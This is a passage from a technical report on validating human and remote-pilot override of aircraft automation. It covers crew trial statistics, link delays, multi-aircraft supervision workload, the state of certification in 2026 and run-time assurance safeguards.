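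Only the first failure in each session counts as unexpected. The applicant can use the remaining time for other faults, but has to report those results separately because the crews were already alert. Giving 12 crews the same fault five times would be much cheaper than testing 60 crews once each. But if a crew that copes once nearly always copes again, 60 successful runs are effectively evidence about 12 crews, and support only the claim that the failure rate is below 22 per cent, rather than below 5 per cent. Repetition can also harm the participants. GAMA warns of fatigue, lost confidence, and pilots using a response learned in the trial on another aircraft where it is wrong.

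### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | How an analyst can make it look too good |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | Time from the start of the fault to the first word or movement that shows a pilot has noticed | Leave crews who never noticed out of the average |
| Correct diagnosis | Share of crews who understand the fault well enough to choose the right action, judged from what they say during the run and just after it | Ask "Did you see that the autopilot had failed?", which supplies the answer |
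| Correct action | Share of crews who complete the action that ends the danger, and how long they take | Stop the clock when a hand first touches the controls |
| Recovery | Share of runs in which the aircraft stays within the chosen limits of height, speed and load | Choose the limits after seeing the results |
| Missed intervention | Share of runs with a fault in which no effective action comes in time | Count late actions as successes |
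| Unnecessary override | Overrides of automation that is working properly, per hour of flight | Run no flights without a fault |

Missed interventions go into the safety calculation, and the other measures help explain them. If crews detect the fault in 2 seconds and then take 15 to choose an action, a louder alert will not help much. EASA also wants applicants to analyse hesitations, doubts and difficulty in finding information, even when nobody makes an outright error. A crew that saves the aircraft after half a minute of confusion does not add to the failure rate, but the confusion is still a finding about the design.

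Unnecessary overrides matter because they can make a flight less safe. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, an applicant would have to compare the same aircraft with and without the override. As an invented example, suppose a fault that would destroy the aircraft occurs once in 100,000 hours, and crews catch 95 per cent of these faults. The override then prevents 9.5 crashes per million hours. If crews also disconnect healthy automation once in 1,000 hours, and one in 100 of those disconnections ends in a crash, they cause 10 crashes per million hours, which is more than they prevent. A trial that contains only faults could not detect the crashes caused by unnecessary overrides.

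Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective, and each needs a different trial:

- For a handover, the human takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. The trial has to show that crews can take control safely.
- For error detection, the human has to spot that the AI is doing something wrong and decide whether to override it. This needs runs in which the AI raises no alert.
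- For synergy, the human overrides wrong outputs and leaves good ones alone, ideally until the pair does better than either could alone. The trial has to mix faulty and fault-free runs, and include runs by the AI without a human.

An airliner's safety case usually needs only the first two kinds of trial. An applicant who claims that a pilot and an AI together are safer than either alone must also run the third.

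Issue 02 of EASA's AI concept paper groups its human-factors guidance under explainability during operation, human-AI teaming, style of interaction, error management and failure management. These headings help in choosing scenarios; testing failure management, for example, requires the AI to fail during the run. But in *HUCAN*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues compared the paper with the methods of SESAR, the EU's air traffic management research programme, and found that EASA lacked standardised methods for assessing human factors and performance indicators specific to AI. Applicants therefore have to propose their own measures and get EASA to agree to them.

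### How many crews the trial needs

Suppose all 60 crews save the aircraft. The failure rate among pilots in general could still be above zero, because the sample may have missed the crews who would fail. If a share p of all crews would fail, the chance that n independent crews all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

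The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 60 crews the bound is 4.9 per cent, so a trial with no failures can only show that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. To show a rate below one in a thousand, the applicant would need about 3,000 crews without a failure. This would require 6,000 pilots and, at two crews a day, more than four years in one simulator.

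Certification trials are usually far smaller. GAMA recommends three to five crews, in line with EASA's guidance and a joint paper by CATA, a group of the Brazilian, European, US and Canadian authorities. If all five crews succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent. (The 3/n shortcut gives 60 per cent, because it is inaccurate for very small samples.)

Five crews are still worth testing because they can reveal common problems. If a display confuses half of all crews, there is a 97 per cent chance that it will confuse at least one of the five. That chance falls to 67 per cent if the display confuses one crew in five, and to 23 per cent if it confuses one in 20. A small trial is therefore a reasonable way to improve a design, but it is misleading for an applicant to present five successful runs as proof that crews will reliably intervene.

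Small samples can also make comparisons look stronger than they are. Martos and Duerksen (2026), in *Recommended FAA Rules for a Generic, Remotely Piloted, Powered-Lift Vehicle*, had three licensed pilots and three people with no flying experience fly the same profile, including failures, in a simulator. The non-pilots had more automation and handled the emergencies more successfully. But if three of the six people succeed and the two set-ups are equally good, all three successes will fall in the more automated group one time in 20 by chance. The groups also differed in experience, so the result can't show how much the automation helped. The result justifies running a larger trial, but it can't be used to estimate how often people would fail.

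Requiring zero failures also rejects good designs. If only 1 per cent of crews would fail, a trial of 60 crews has a 45 per cent chance of including at least one failure. After a single failure, the upper bound rises to 7.7 per cent, and the applicant will be tempted to run the trial again and report only the clean one. Repeating the trial makes a false pass more likely. A design with a true failure rate of 5 per cent passes one 60-crew trial about 5 per cent of the time, but has a 13 per cent chance of passing at least one of three. A better plan is to test 93 crews and permit one failure from the start. A pass still supports the claim that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, and a design with a true rate of 1 per cent passes 76 per cent of the time instead of 55.

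Measuring the rate of unnecessary overrides takes even more data. If none occur in 60 hours of fault-free flight, an applicant can claim only that the rate is below about one in 20 hours. The applicant will probably have to estimate the rate from service experience with similar automation.

### Combining the human with the automation

Take automation that fails dangerously once in 100,000 flight hours, and assume that the human misses 5 per cent of those failures, which is about the most that 60 perfect runs can rule out. The combined rate is

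10⁻⁵ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

or 5 in 10 million hours. This is 500 times the limit of one in a billion for a catastrophic failure condition. The FAA may accept a calculated rate up to three times the limit as being "on the order of" it, which makes little difference here.

The FAA traces the limit to British rules for Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so the allowance for all systems together was 10⁻⁷ per hour. It later assumed that an aircraft had up to a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them. The rate of the single fault in this example is five times the allowance for all systems together.

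The table shows how reliable the automation has to be if the applicant uses the upper bound from the trial as the human's failure rate.

| Crews tested, none failing | Upper bound on the human's failure rate | Highest fault rate that meets the 10⁻⁹ limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| 20 | 14% | 7.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 60 | 4.9% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 300 | 1% | 10⁻⁷ |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10⁻⁶ |
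| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10⁻⁵ |

By this calculation, if all five crews in a trial succeed, the automation can be allowed to fail only about twice as often as it could with nobody on board. If all sixty crews in a trial succeed, the factor is 20. That may help a design that is already close to the limit, but not one that misses it by a factor of thousands.

The multiplication also assumes that crews are as likely to cope with the real fault as they were in the trial. A fault caused by ice may come in turbulence, at night, while the crew is dealing with another problem. If the trial took place in calm daylight, 5 per cent is too low for the flights on which the fault occurs.

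### Whether to put a number on crew error

The FAA doesn't ask applicants for this calculation because it considers crew-error probabilities infeasible to quantify. It gives full credit for actions that crews can reasonably be expected to complete. In its guidance on section 25.1302, the FAA adds that no validated method can reliably predict how likely errors are or every sequence of events they might be part of. It also considers it infeasible to set criteria for error frequency in evaluations. Applicants may still use a quantitative approach, but they should establish that it is valid.

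This caution is justified partly because a pilot's error rate is less stable than the failure rate of a given type of valve, which engineers can measure on a test stand. The pilot's rate depends on the display, the weather, the time of day and what happened five minutes earlier, so a figure from one cockpit may be badly wrong in another. An official error rate could also let an applicant with a confusing display multiply it by the fault rate, meet the limit and leave the display as it is. The FAA instead wants a separate, methodical examination of errors, which directs attention to the design.

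GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) describes a method in which specialists in human factors, flight operations, system design and safety go through the crew's tasks, identify possible errors, and rate the severity of each with and without the design's protections. GAMA argues that this can cover more errors than a trial, because rare errors may never occur in a trial and deliberately provoking them may alert the participants. The method uses severity classes similar to those for equipment, but does not treat an error as a failure condition.

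The official approach is weak because it leaves out the probability of crew failure, which amounts to assuming it is zero, and no trial can show that crews never fail. The FAA is much stricter about equipment. Where a designer cannot eliminate a hidden failure that could contribute to a catastrophe, one accepted way to limit the risk is to keep the probability that the failure is present at or below one in a thousand. A crew that misses 5 per cent of faults has a failure rate 50 times that limit, yet may receive full credit.

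The difficulty of predicting errors is also a weaker objection than it seems, because nobody needs a theory of human error to see that 3 of 20 crews flew into the ground. A result like that should be enough to reject the applicant's assumption. Similarly, when an applicant cannot validate a critical assumption, the FAA's rules for uncertain data call for extra conservatism in the analysis or the design, or evidence that the conclusion does not depend on the uncertain value.

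Applied to crews, this would mean repeating the safety calculation twice, first with the trial's upper bound on the crew's error rate and then with a crew that never intervenes. If the design meets its limit in the original calculation and both repeats, the exact error rate hardly matters. If it passes only with a perfect crew, the applicant is relying on a level of performance that no trial of practical size can demonstrate. The difficulty of measuring crew error is a reason to give the crew less credit in the calculation.

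### Organising and reporting the evidence

HUCAN, the SESAR project that Lanzi and colleagues describe, tried to give such assessments a standard order. Its cycle has seven steps:

1. Set the objectives, scope and criteria for acceptable performance.
2. Describe the people, equipment, tasks and assumptions.
3. Identify what can vary, from normal reaction times to rare system failures.
4. Construct critical scenarios from those variations.
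5. Assess performance in the scenarios.
6. Combine the results and compare them with the criteria.
7. If the results are too uncertain to support a decision, improve the data or the methods and repeat the assessment.

Setting the criteria before choosing the scenarios and seeing the results protects against some of the shortcuts above. The last step is especially useful for small trials. Five perfect runs would often leave too much uncertainty to support a decision, so the applicant would have to collect more data instead of declaring a pass.

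HUCAN also offers methods including simulations with real operators and "Wizard of Oz" trials, in which a hidden person stands in for automation that doesn't exist yet. Wizard of Oz trials let an applicant test an interface early, but they are poor evidence that an override works, because the hidden person's mistakes may be easier to understand than the finished system's.

A group of experts that included EASA staff found the approach sound and useful, but developers found it hard to apply and asked for operational guidelines. The project was designed for air traffic management, so an aircraft manufacturer would need its authority's agreement before using the approach. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting who oversees the AI, with what tools and within what organisation. The template would help an assessor spot an overseer who is responsible for preventing harm but has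 no real power to do so.

EASA specifies much of what a report on a human-factors assessment should contain: the equipment and its limitations, the number and type of pilots, the scenarios, the briefing and training, the observers, the data, and an analysis of every human performance issue with a proposed remedy. An assessor can use this list to check for most of the shortcuts, and should ask questions about a list of company pilots, a briefing that mentions autopilot failures, or 60 runs by 12 crews. EASA's list does not mention discarded runs, so the assessor should ask for those separately, including why and on what date the applicant decided to discard each one.

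## Validating an override exercised from the ground

A trial in a cockpit simulator can't show whether someone on the ground could have saved the same aircraft. A pilot on board feels the nose drop and hears the engines change. A remote pilot gets instrument readings and perhaps a camera picture, slightly delayed, and has to send each command back over a radio link that can fail or be jammed. They may also be looking after several other aircraft.

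Validation starts with the physical cues that an operator on the ground lacks, because their absence delays the rest of the operator's response. When the autopilot fails with a hardover, a pilot on board feels a jolt, but an operator on the ground notices nothing until a display changes or an alert sounds. The applicant can add artificial cues, such as a tone or a vibrating seat, but then has to show that operators notice them and what happens when the cues fail.

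### The command path and its delays

The aircraft measures its state and transmits it to the ground station, which displays it. The operator responds, the station transmits the command, and the aircraft checks it and carries it out. The link delays both the state data and the command, so the time test must include the round-trip delay.

Part of that delay is the time the signal takes to travel. A geostationary satellite orbits at about 35,800 kilometres, so a signal relayed through one takes at least 0.24 seconds each way, or 0.48 seconds for the round trip, before any processing. Using satellites in low orbit removes most of the travel time but not the processing time. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Ground Control ArduPilot Demonstrate MAVLink Telemetry Over Iridium Certus* (2026) reports tests over the low-orbiting Iridium network with a modem designed for drones. With suitable settings,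 round trips typically took 0.6 to 1.6 seconds.

The table adds such delays to the approach example, where an autopilot fault at 200 feet leaves 6.1 seconds to respond.

| Round-trip delay | Time left for the operator | Operators who act in time |
|---|---|---|
| None (pilot on board) | 6.1 seconds | 73% |
| 0.6 seconds | 5.5 seconds | 68% |
| 1 second | 5.1 seconds | 64% |
| 1.6 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 57% |

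These figures assume that remote operators respond as quickly as pilots on board once the picture reaches them, which is optimistic given the cues they lack. An applicant should also use a delay near the top of the measured range, not the average.

Voice is also delayed if the remote pilot talks to air traffic control through a radio on the aircraft, because the conversation has to cross the link between the ground station and the aircraft. Hayashi, Keeler and colleagues (2022) tested one-way voice delays based on estimates at the time: 400 milliseconds for a ground-based link, 900 for a satellite link and 2,000 for a long satellite link. All three exceed the FAA's limit of 390 milliseconds. A telephone line from the ground station to the controller would avoid the link, but other pilots on the frequency would no longer hear the exchange.

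When a controller needs a remotely piloted aircraft to move out of another aircraft's way, people add far more delay than the radio does. The controller works out an instruction and passes it to the remote pilot, who confirms it, enters it and sends it to the aircraft. *Impact of Latency and Reliability on Separation Assurance with Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (Bulusu, Chatterji et al., 2022) cites an experiment in which these steps took up to a minute with pilots flying a simulated Predator B drone by stick and rudder.

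Bulusu and colleagues at NASA simulated 100 flights arriving at an airport over about four hours. Ten, 30 or 50 of them were remotely piloted, and these were either ATR 72 turboprops or smaller Cessna 208s. The team ran 180 simulations in total, varying the response time from 0 to 120 seconds and the share of lost messages from 0 to 50 per cent. With no delay and no lost messages, every aircraft near the airport stayed at least 3 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically from the others.

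That remained true with response times of up to 30 seconds and fewer than 20 per cent of messages lost, even when half the traffic was remotely piloted. In the worst case, with a response time of 120 seconds and 50 per cent of messages lost, between 15 and 22 pairs of aircraft came too close. The faster ATR 72 did worse than the Cessna. The next response time tested after 30 seconds was 60, so the results don't show where between the two the problems begin. The simulations also left out wind, navigation errors and any onboard system for avoiding traffic, so Bulusu and colleagues expect real requirements to be tighter.

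In most scenarios, average arrival delays fell as the responses got worse. With 50 ATR 72s and a fifth of messages lost, the average delay fell from 96.5 to 48.5 seconds as the response time rose from 0 to 120 seconds. Aircraft that did not follow instructions to fly around other traffic arrived sooner. An operating company that judged its remote pilots by punctuality could therefore mistake a failing command path for a good one.

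A one-second link delay hardly matters when there are 30 seconds to avoid traffic, but on the approach it means that nine fewer operators in 100 override in time. An applicant therefore has to base the link's delay requirement on the most urgent override in the safety case.

### Flying by hand through a delay

Delay does more harm to hand-flying than to a single command, because a pilot who flies by hand keeps correcting. Suppose a remote pilot sees the aircraft sinking and pulls up. Nothing seems to happen, so the pilot pulls harder. Then both corrections arrive, the aircraft climbs too steeply, and by the time the pilot sees the climb, it needs a large correction the other way.

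A simple textbook model shows where this becomes dangerous. The pilot corrects in proportion to the error, but sees and acts on it late:

rate of correction = K × (the error τ seconds ago)

K measures how aggressively the pilot corrects, and τ is the total delay. If K × τ is below about 0.37, the aircraft settles without overshooting. Between 0.37 and 1.57 (π/2), it overshoots but still settles. Above 1.57, each swing is larger than the last.

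Suppose a pilot on board has a delay of 0.3 seconds between eye and hand, and corrects with K = 2 per second. The product of K and the delay is 0.6, and the aircraft settles after a small overshoot. If the link adds a second of delay, the product becomes 2.6 and the same technique makes the aircraft swing out of control. The remote pilot has to correct much more gently, so a correction of the same quality takes more than four times as long (1.3 ÷ 0.3). Real pilots learn to anticipate and real aircraft respond in more complicated ways, but practice can't remove the delay.

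Designers tend to give remote operators commands such as "hold", "climb away" or "land at the alternative site" and leave rapid corrections to computers on the aircraft, so a second of delay makes the manoeuvre start a second late but does not make it unstable. The FAA's pending Part 108 rule may also restrict manual control.

The drawback is that the override depends on automation, which may share a faulty sensor with the failed autopilot. For each failure condition, the applicant has to show which equipment would carry out the command and that this equipment would still work after the failure.

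### When the link fails

An override that depends on the radio link cannot protect against failures that also cut the link. An electrical fault may disable the autopilot and the radio together. A steep bank can point the antenna away from the satellite just as the operator tries to level the wings.

Even when the failures are independent, the operator can intervene only while the link is available. If a fault that occurs at 10⁻⁵ per flight hour is catastrophic unless someone intervenes, the link must be available at least 99.99 per cent of the time to meet the limit, even if the operator never makes a mistake.

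The aircraft therefore needs a plan for what it will do if it loses the link, and the operator has to know that plan.

| Stage | What the aircraft does | What the applicant has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Registers that the regular messages from the ground have stopped | How many missing messages count as a loss, and how the operator learns of it |
| Waiting | Continues its flight or holds its position | How long to wait for the link to return, in each phase of flight |
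| Pre-planned route | Flies a stored route and transmits a code that alerts controllers | Whether the route is clear of terrain and crowds, within reach, and known to the controllers |
| Ending the flight | Lands at a stored site or, as a last resort, terminates the flight | What happens if someone is on the landing site, and when termination is the lesser danger |

The time an aircraft waits after losing its link before it diverts is a compromise between frequent diversions and a slow reaction. If a link drops out for more than 2 seconds four times an hour, but for more than 30 seconds only once in 100 hours, an aircraft that waits 2 seconds would divert 400 times in 100 hours, and each diversion would disturb other traffic. An aircraft that waits 30 seconds would divert once, but at 100 knots it would fly almost a mile before reacting. That may be harmless in cruise. On final approach,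 the aircraft would land before the 30 seconds were up, so the applicant has to decide whether it should continue the landing or climb away.

The link can fail in one direction only, so the operator's display may look normal even though commands no longer reach the aircraft. The aircraft therefore needs to acknowledge every command, and the ground station needs to alert the operator if no acknowledgement arrives. When a lost link returns, it may deliver old commands. An order to descend that was right when the operator sent it may be wrong 40 seconds later, so the aircraft should reject commands that have expired.

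An attacker might jam the link, send false commands over it, or record a genuine "land now" and transmit it again later. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2023), reports that ICAO's standards for the link include authentication, which shows that a command came from the right station, as well as protection against alteration and replay. But encryption doesn't stop jamming, which drowns the signal in noise. A second link on a different frequency band may help. If the attacker jams both bands, the aircraft has only its lost-link plan, so the applicant should also check that the plan doesn't rely on satellite navigation, which an attacker can jam at the same time.

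Testing has to cover other link failures besides a clean loss in cruise. Engineers can cut the link on a test rig in each phase of flight, in one direction at a time, during a transfer between ground stations, and halfway through a command. Flight tests can then confirm the rig results for the less dangerous cases.

### Responding to other aircraft

A remote pilot cannot look out of the window for traffic, so they rely on a detect-and-avoid system, which uses sensors to find nearby aircraft and suggests how to stay clear of them. The US standards body RTCA published performance standards for these systems in 2017. The standards are meant to keep aircraft "well clear" of each other, which means far enough apart that coming any closer is a warning of a possible collision but not yet a near miss.

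Much of the evidence comes from NASA simulations. Shively and Fern (2016), who briefed an FAA committee on the work, wanted to know how much of the available time the pilot uses, and therefore what information a traffic display must contain. Pilots in these simulations stayed well clear of traffic more often when they had more warning, and when the traffic appeared on their main map instead of a separate display.

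*A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) describes the usual two-stage procedure. On a yellow alert, the remote pilot agrees a manoeuvre with the controller before making it. On a red alert, the pilot manoeuvres immediately and tells the controller afterwards. In one version of NASA's alerts, yellow meant that the aircraft would lose its safe distance within 75 seconds, and red meant within 25 seconds.

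A yellow alert at 75 seconds gives the pilot 50 seconds before it turns red. In a 2018 NASA simulation, the radio calls took about 8.6 seconds on average when the pilot controlled one aircraft. That leaves about 41 seconds to notice the alert, choose a manoeuvre, get the controller's attention and send the command, which is plenty for someone watching the display. The red stage would be too short for a sequence like the one in the Predator experiment, which took up to a minute, so it makes sense to drop the prior call at that stage.

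Applicants can simulate thousands of traffic encounters, but the results depend on how they model the pilot. In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Stroeve, of the Dutch research centre NLR, argues that validation has relied heavily on such simulations while giving limited consideration to sensor errors and variation in human performance. *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024) argues that the pilot model is critical when evaluating one system, ACAS Xu. If every simulated pilot responds after exactly 5 seconds, even a million encounters will include no slow pilots, and the failures that matter most will never appear. An applicant should run the simulation with the full range of response times from trials with people, including the runs in which nobody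 responded.

NASA's early research also assumed that each pilot controlled one aircraft. Rorie, Monk and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-UAS HITL*, explain that the resulting requirements for displays and alerts did not account for one person controlling several. Their simulation gave pilots one, three or five aircraft. The pilots' average call to the controller became slightly shorter, from 8.6 seconds with one aircraft to 7.9 with five, but the length of a call doesn't show how long a pilot took to begin it after an alert.

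### One supervisor, several aircraft

Suppose one person supervises ten aircraft, and each needs help twice an hour for two minutes. The work comes to

10 × 2 × 2 = 40 minutes in every hour

so the supervisor is busy 67 per cent of the time. An urgent call that arrives at a random moment finds the supervisor occupied about two times in three.

How long an urgent call waits depends on how the supervisor treats it. If calls arrive at random and wait their turn, the average wait is 2 minutes. If the urgent call goes to the front but the supervisor first finishes the current task, the average wait is 40 seconds, because a task is in progress two times in three, with a minute left on average.

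That is far too long for the failure at 200 feet. With a one-second link delay, 64 per cent of free supervisors would act in time. But only a third are free, and a busy one would rarely finish within the few seconds available, so little more than 21 per cent of all supervisors would act in time. Even for traffic alerts, the same reasoning implies that about 39 per cent of yellow alerts would turn red before this supervisor looked at them, and in 25 per cent the aircraft would lose its safe distance.

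A supervisor could instead drop the current task. This rule is better for emergencies, but the applicant has to test it, because the supervisor needs a few seconds to work out which aircraft is in trouble and what it was doing, and may forget the task they left.

Saephan and Sadler used measurements and found almost the same load. In an earlier NASA simulation, 12 licensed pilots managed either four or twelve air taxis between San Jose and San Francisco and made the routine radio calls for each aircraft. With twelve aircraft, the pilots reported a workload near the top of the scale. Saephan and Sadler took 1,075 call durations from the recordings, averaging about 14 seconds, and then simulated 1,000 half-hour sessions for each number of aircraft from four to twelve.

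| Aircraft | Share of time the pilot is busy | Average wait before a call begins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds |
| 6 | 42% | 10 seconds |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds |
| 10 | 68% | 30 seconds |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds |

Increasing the number of aircraft from four to twelve makes the wait almost ten times as long. In one simulated session with twelve aircraft, the pilot went 11 minutes 30 seconds without a break.

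Earlier research on other kinds of supervision found that performance suffers when people are busy more than 70 per cent of the time or less than 40 per cent. On that basis, six to ten aircraft per person would be acceptable, though Saephan and Sadler say the range may not apply to this kind of work. More fundamentally, their table does not establish a safe number of aircraft per person, because it counts only routine radio calls, with nothing going wrong, and allows no time for switching between aircraft.

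The time a supervisor needs to switch between aircraft matters a great deal near the limit of their workload. If the supervisor in the first example needs an extra half-minute per call to understand the aircraft's situation, the load rises from 67 to 83 per cent and the average wait for a turn rises from 2 minutes to more than 6. Better automation that halved the number of calls would cut the wait to 30 seconds. A NASA working group has suggested that workload depends more on how often aircraft need help than on how many there are. A certificate that permits "ten aircraft per supervisor" would therefore be a poor safeguard. A limit on the supervisor's measured load, with a rule for what happens when it is exceeded, would reflect the actual risk more closely.

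Sharing aircraft among a team only modestly reduces the chance that no supervisor is free to intervene. If two supervisors share twenty aircraft with the same needs, the chance that both are busy is about 53 per cent under standard queueing assumptions, compared with 67 per cent for one supervisor with ten. A supervisor who is free may also know nothing about the aircraft in trouble.

All these calculations assume that calls arrive independently, but a thunderstorm, a jammer or a failed ground station can affect every aircraft at once. If all ten then need two minutes of the supervisor's time each, the last waits 18 minutes. The safety case has to cover that event separately, and in most designs the aircraft will have to stay safe without help until the supervisor gets to them.

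Experiments have not produced an agreed ratio of aircraft to operators. Aerospace America reports that Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended a presentation of tests at NASA's Langley centre, took the results to show that more than four aircraft per person would be problematic. Politowicz, one of the researchers, cautioned that the results might not apply to every kind of drone operation, because the limit depends on what the operator has to do. On a small scale, some companies already have teams that share a larger number of small drones, and by November 2024 five US companies had certificates to deliver packages this way in limited areas.

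A trial of multi-aircraft supervision should follow the same rules as a cockpit trial, with some additions. The testers should reproduce the link's delay and dropouts, which would be missing if the simulator were next to the control station. They should start the fault at random moments, so that supervisors are as likely to be busy with other work as they would be in service. The quiet period before the fault still matters when there are few aircraft. Three aircraft with the needs in the example would occupy a supervisor for only 20 per cent of the time, and boredom may then be a greater danger than overload.

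### Certification in late 2026

ICAO's standards for remotely piloted aircraft have just begun to apply. Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*, from ICAO's magazine, gives 26 November 2026 as the start date for Annex 6, Part IV, which covers international flights and requires the operating company to hold a special certificate. According to Freight News, the standards for type certificates apply from the same day and cover the remote pilot station as well as the aircraft. A manufacturer therefore can't certify the aircraft and leave the ground equipment to its customers. This change is important for an override because the control, display and alert are all in the station.

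The ICAO standards are incomplete, however. Unmanned Airspace lists licensing, airworthiness, operator authorisation and safety management as in place, while ICAO is still finalising its provisions on detect-and-avoid, link procedures and integration with air traffic management. In 2023 ITU also described ICAO's work on the required link performance as unfinished. The missing parts therefore include those an applicant would most like to copy into a specification, such as the acceptable delay. ICAO standards also bind states, which write them into national law, so the applicant still has to satisfy a national authority.

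China has gone furthest in carrying passengers on pilotless aircraft. EHang's EH216-S is a small electric aircraft with no pilot on board, so any override has to come from the ground. *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026) reports that the aircraft has type, production and airworthiness certificates, and that in 2025 a joint venture received an operating certificate for pilotless passenger flights. An EHang executive said there had been more than 5,000 passenger flights in the city of Hefei.

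The certificates have not been enough to open a public service. In *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, 吴 (2026) reports that EHang was still waiting in August for approval to sell tickets in Hefei. The company blamed the delay on general caution after a serious accident in late June involving a piloted light aircraft. In the autumn, Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* (2026) called the delay in China indefinite.

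EHang also reports nearly 100,000 safe flights by the EH216 series. If none of them had a serious accident, the accident rate is below about 3 in 100,000 flights with 95 per cent confidence. At ten minutes a flight, that limit is roughly 2 in 10,000 per hour, which is far too high to show that the aircraft meets the rates certification requires for catastrophic failures. The flights are even weaker evidence that the override works, because it may never have been needed. An assessor would want to know how often people on the ground intervened, how long they took, and how often the link was down.

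Wisk has applied for an FAA type certificate for its four-seat-class air taxi, the Gen 6, which first flew around the turn of the year, as Australian Flying's *Wisk Completes First Flight of Generation 6 Autonomous eVTOL* (2026) reports. Wisk's *Optimizing Human-System Interaction* calls the people who will oversee the aircraft from the ground "Multi-Vehicle Supervisors". Wisk and NASA have simulated one supervisor overseeing three aircraft, according to AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*. They measured response times, task delays, awareness and workload in both routine operations and emergencies. These are the right things to measure, but AVweb gives no results.

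AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026) describes a landing pad in California where Wisk's Gen 6 is due to progress from hovering to more advanced manoeuvres by early 2028, including landings and missed approaches without GPS. Those tests are directly relevant to what the aircraft could do if someone jammed its navigation. The FAA's draft standards for such pads do not yet cover aircraft without pilots, because the agency wants to do more research first.

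In an aircraft like this, the software carries out whatever the supervisor commands, so evidence about the software is also evidence about the override. A lawsuit reported in *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit* (Popa, 2026) therefore has some bearing on validation. A former software manager alleges that Wisk cut testing required by the FAA to meet a 2025 flight deadline, and dismissed her after she raised it. An assessor can check the testing allegation without waiting for the court by comparing the test records with the agreed plan. Archer Aviation has since bought Wisk from Boeing, completing the purchase in December, and Boeing keeps access to the autonomy technology for its own aircraft (Browning, 2026, *Archer completes acquisition of Boeing’s Wisk, Insitu and SkyGrid*).

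Reliable Robotics, also in California, is adding automation to an existing aircraft, the Cessna 208 Caravan. In 2023 the FAA accepted its certification plan, and the company flew a Caravan with nobody on board while a remote pilot supervised. Starting from a familiar aircraft helps with validation because the applicant can give the same failures to pilots in the cockpit and pilots on the ground, and directly measure how many more aircraft are lost when the pilot is on the ground. EHang and Wisk cannot make that comparison because their aircraft have no cockpit.

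## Deciding what to do where human intervention is too slow or unreliable

When trials show that people can't reliably stop a failure in time, the applicant has four main choices. The table applies them to the approach example, in which an autopilot fault at 200 feet leaves 6.1 seconds to respond and 27 per cent of operators act too late.

| Choice | In the approach example | What it costs | Evidence it needs |
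|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the operation | Pilots disconnect the autopilot by 400 feet | More flying by hand, and fewer landings in poor visibility | A new time calculation and trial, and proof that crews will respect the limit or that software enforces it |
| Limit what the automation may command | A fault can steepen the path to only 4.5 degrees | Less accurate flying in gusty wind | Rig tests of the limiter, and proof that the same fault can't disable it |
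| Add an independent automatic safeguard | A separate monitor breaks off the approach | Extra sensors and computers, and some needless go-arounds | Failure analysis, thousands of automated simulator runs, and flight tests of the recovery |
| Certify the function without crediting a human | The autopilot meets the 10⁻⁹ limit by itself | Several autopilot channels, with more development and maintenance | Analysis of the design, including anything that could make the channels fail together |

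The first two choices are usually the cheapest, but they may not be enough. In the earlier calculation, applying both still left about 1 per cent of operators acting too late. If the fault occurs at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the crash rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the rate allowed for a catastrophe. Limits on the automation work best when they make the fault harmless. If the autopilot could steepen the path only slightly, so that the worst result was a hard landing, the safety case would no longer depend on the crew reacting quickly.

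No applicant can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour through test flights. That would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or a thousand years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. The evidence has to come from the design instead, as it does for airliners that land automatically in fog. This is much harder for a neural network, because three identical copies would all make the same mistake.

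### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance lets an aircraft use a complex controller that nobody has fully verified, with a simpler system ready to take over if that controller endangers the aircraft. It is an alternative to design-time assurance, in which engineers show before the flight that the controller itself will behave correctly. The standard for run-time assurance is F3269, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Its title once covered only unmanned aircraft, according to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, a group that includes FAA and Boeing staff, but now covers aircraft systems in general.

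In the dive from the first section, an aircraft loses 100 feet per second from a height of 3,000 feet. A safeguard would work like this:

1. A monitor measures height and sink rate, using sensors that the autopilot does not depend on.
2. Many times a second, it calculates the lowest height at which a recovery can begin. Pulling up at 0.2 g uses 100² ÷ (2 × 6.44) ≈ 776 feet. If the monitor and the switch take half a second, the aircraft loses another 50 feet, and the designers might add 100 feet for measurement errors. The total, 926 feet, is the switching condition.
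3. If the aircraft is still diving at 926 feet, the monitor disconnects the autopilot and engages the fallback, a simple, verified controller that levels the wings, pulls up and climbs.
4. The fallback flies the aircraft until a pilot takes over. On an aircraft without a pilot, it needs a safe way to end the flight or a verified rule for switching back.

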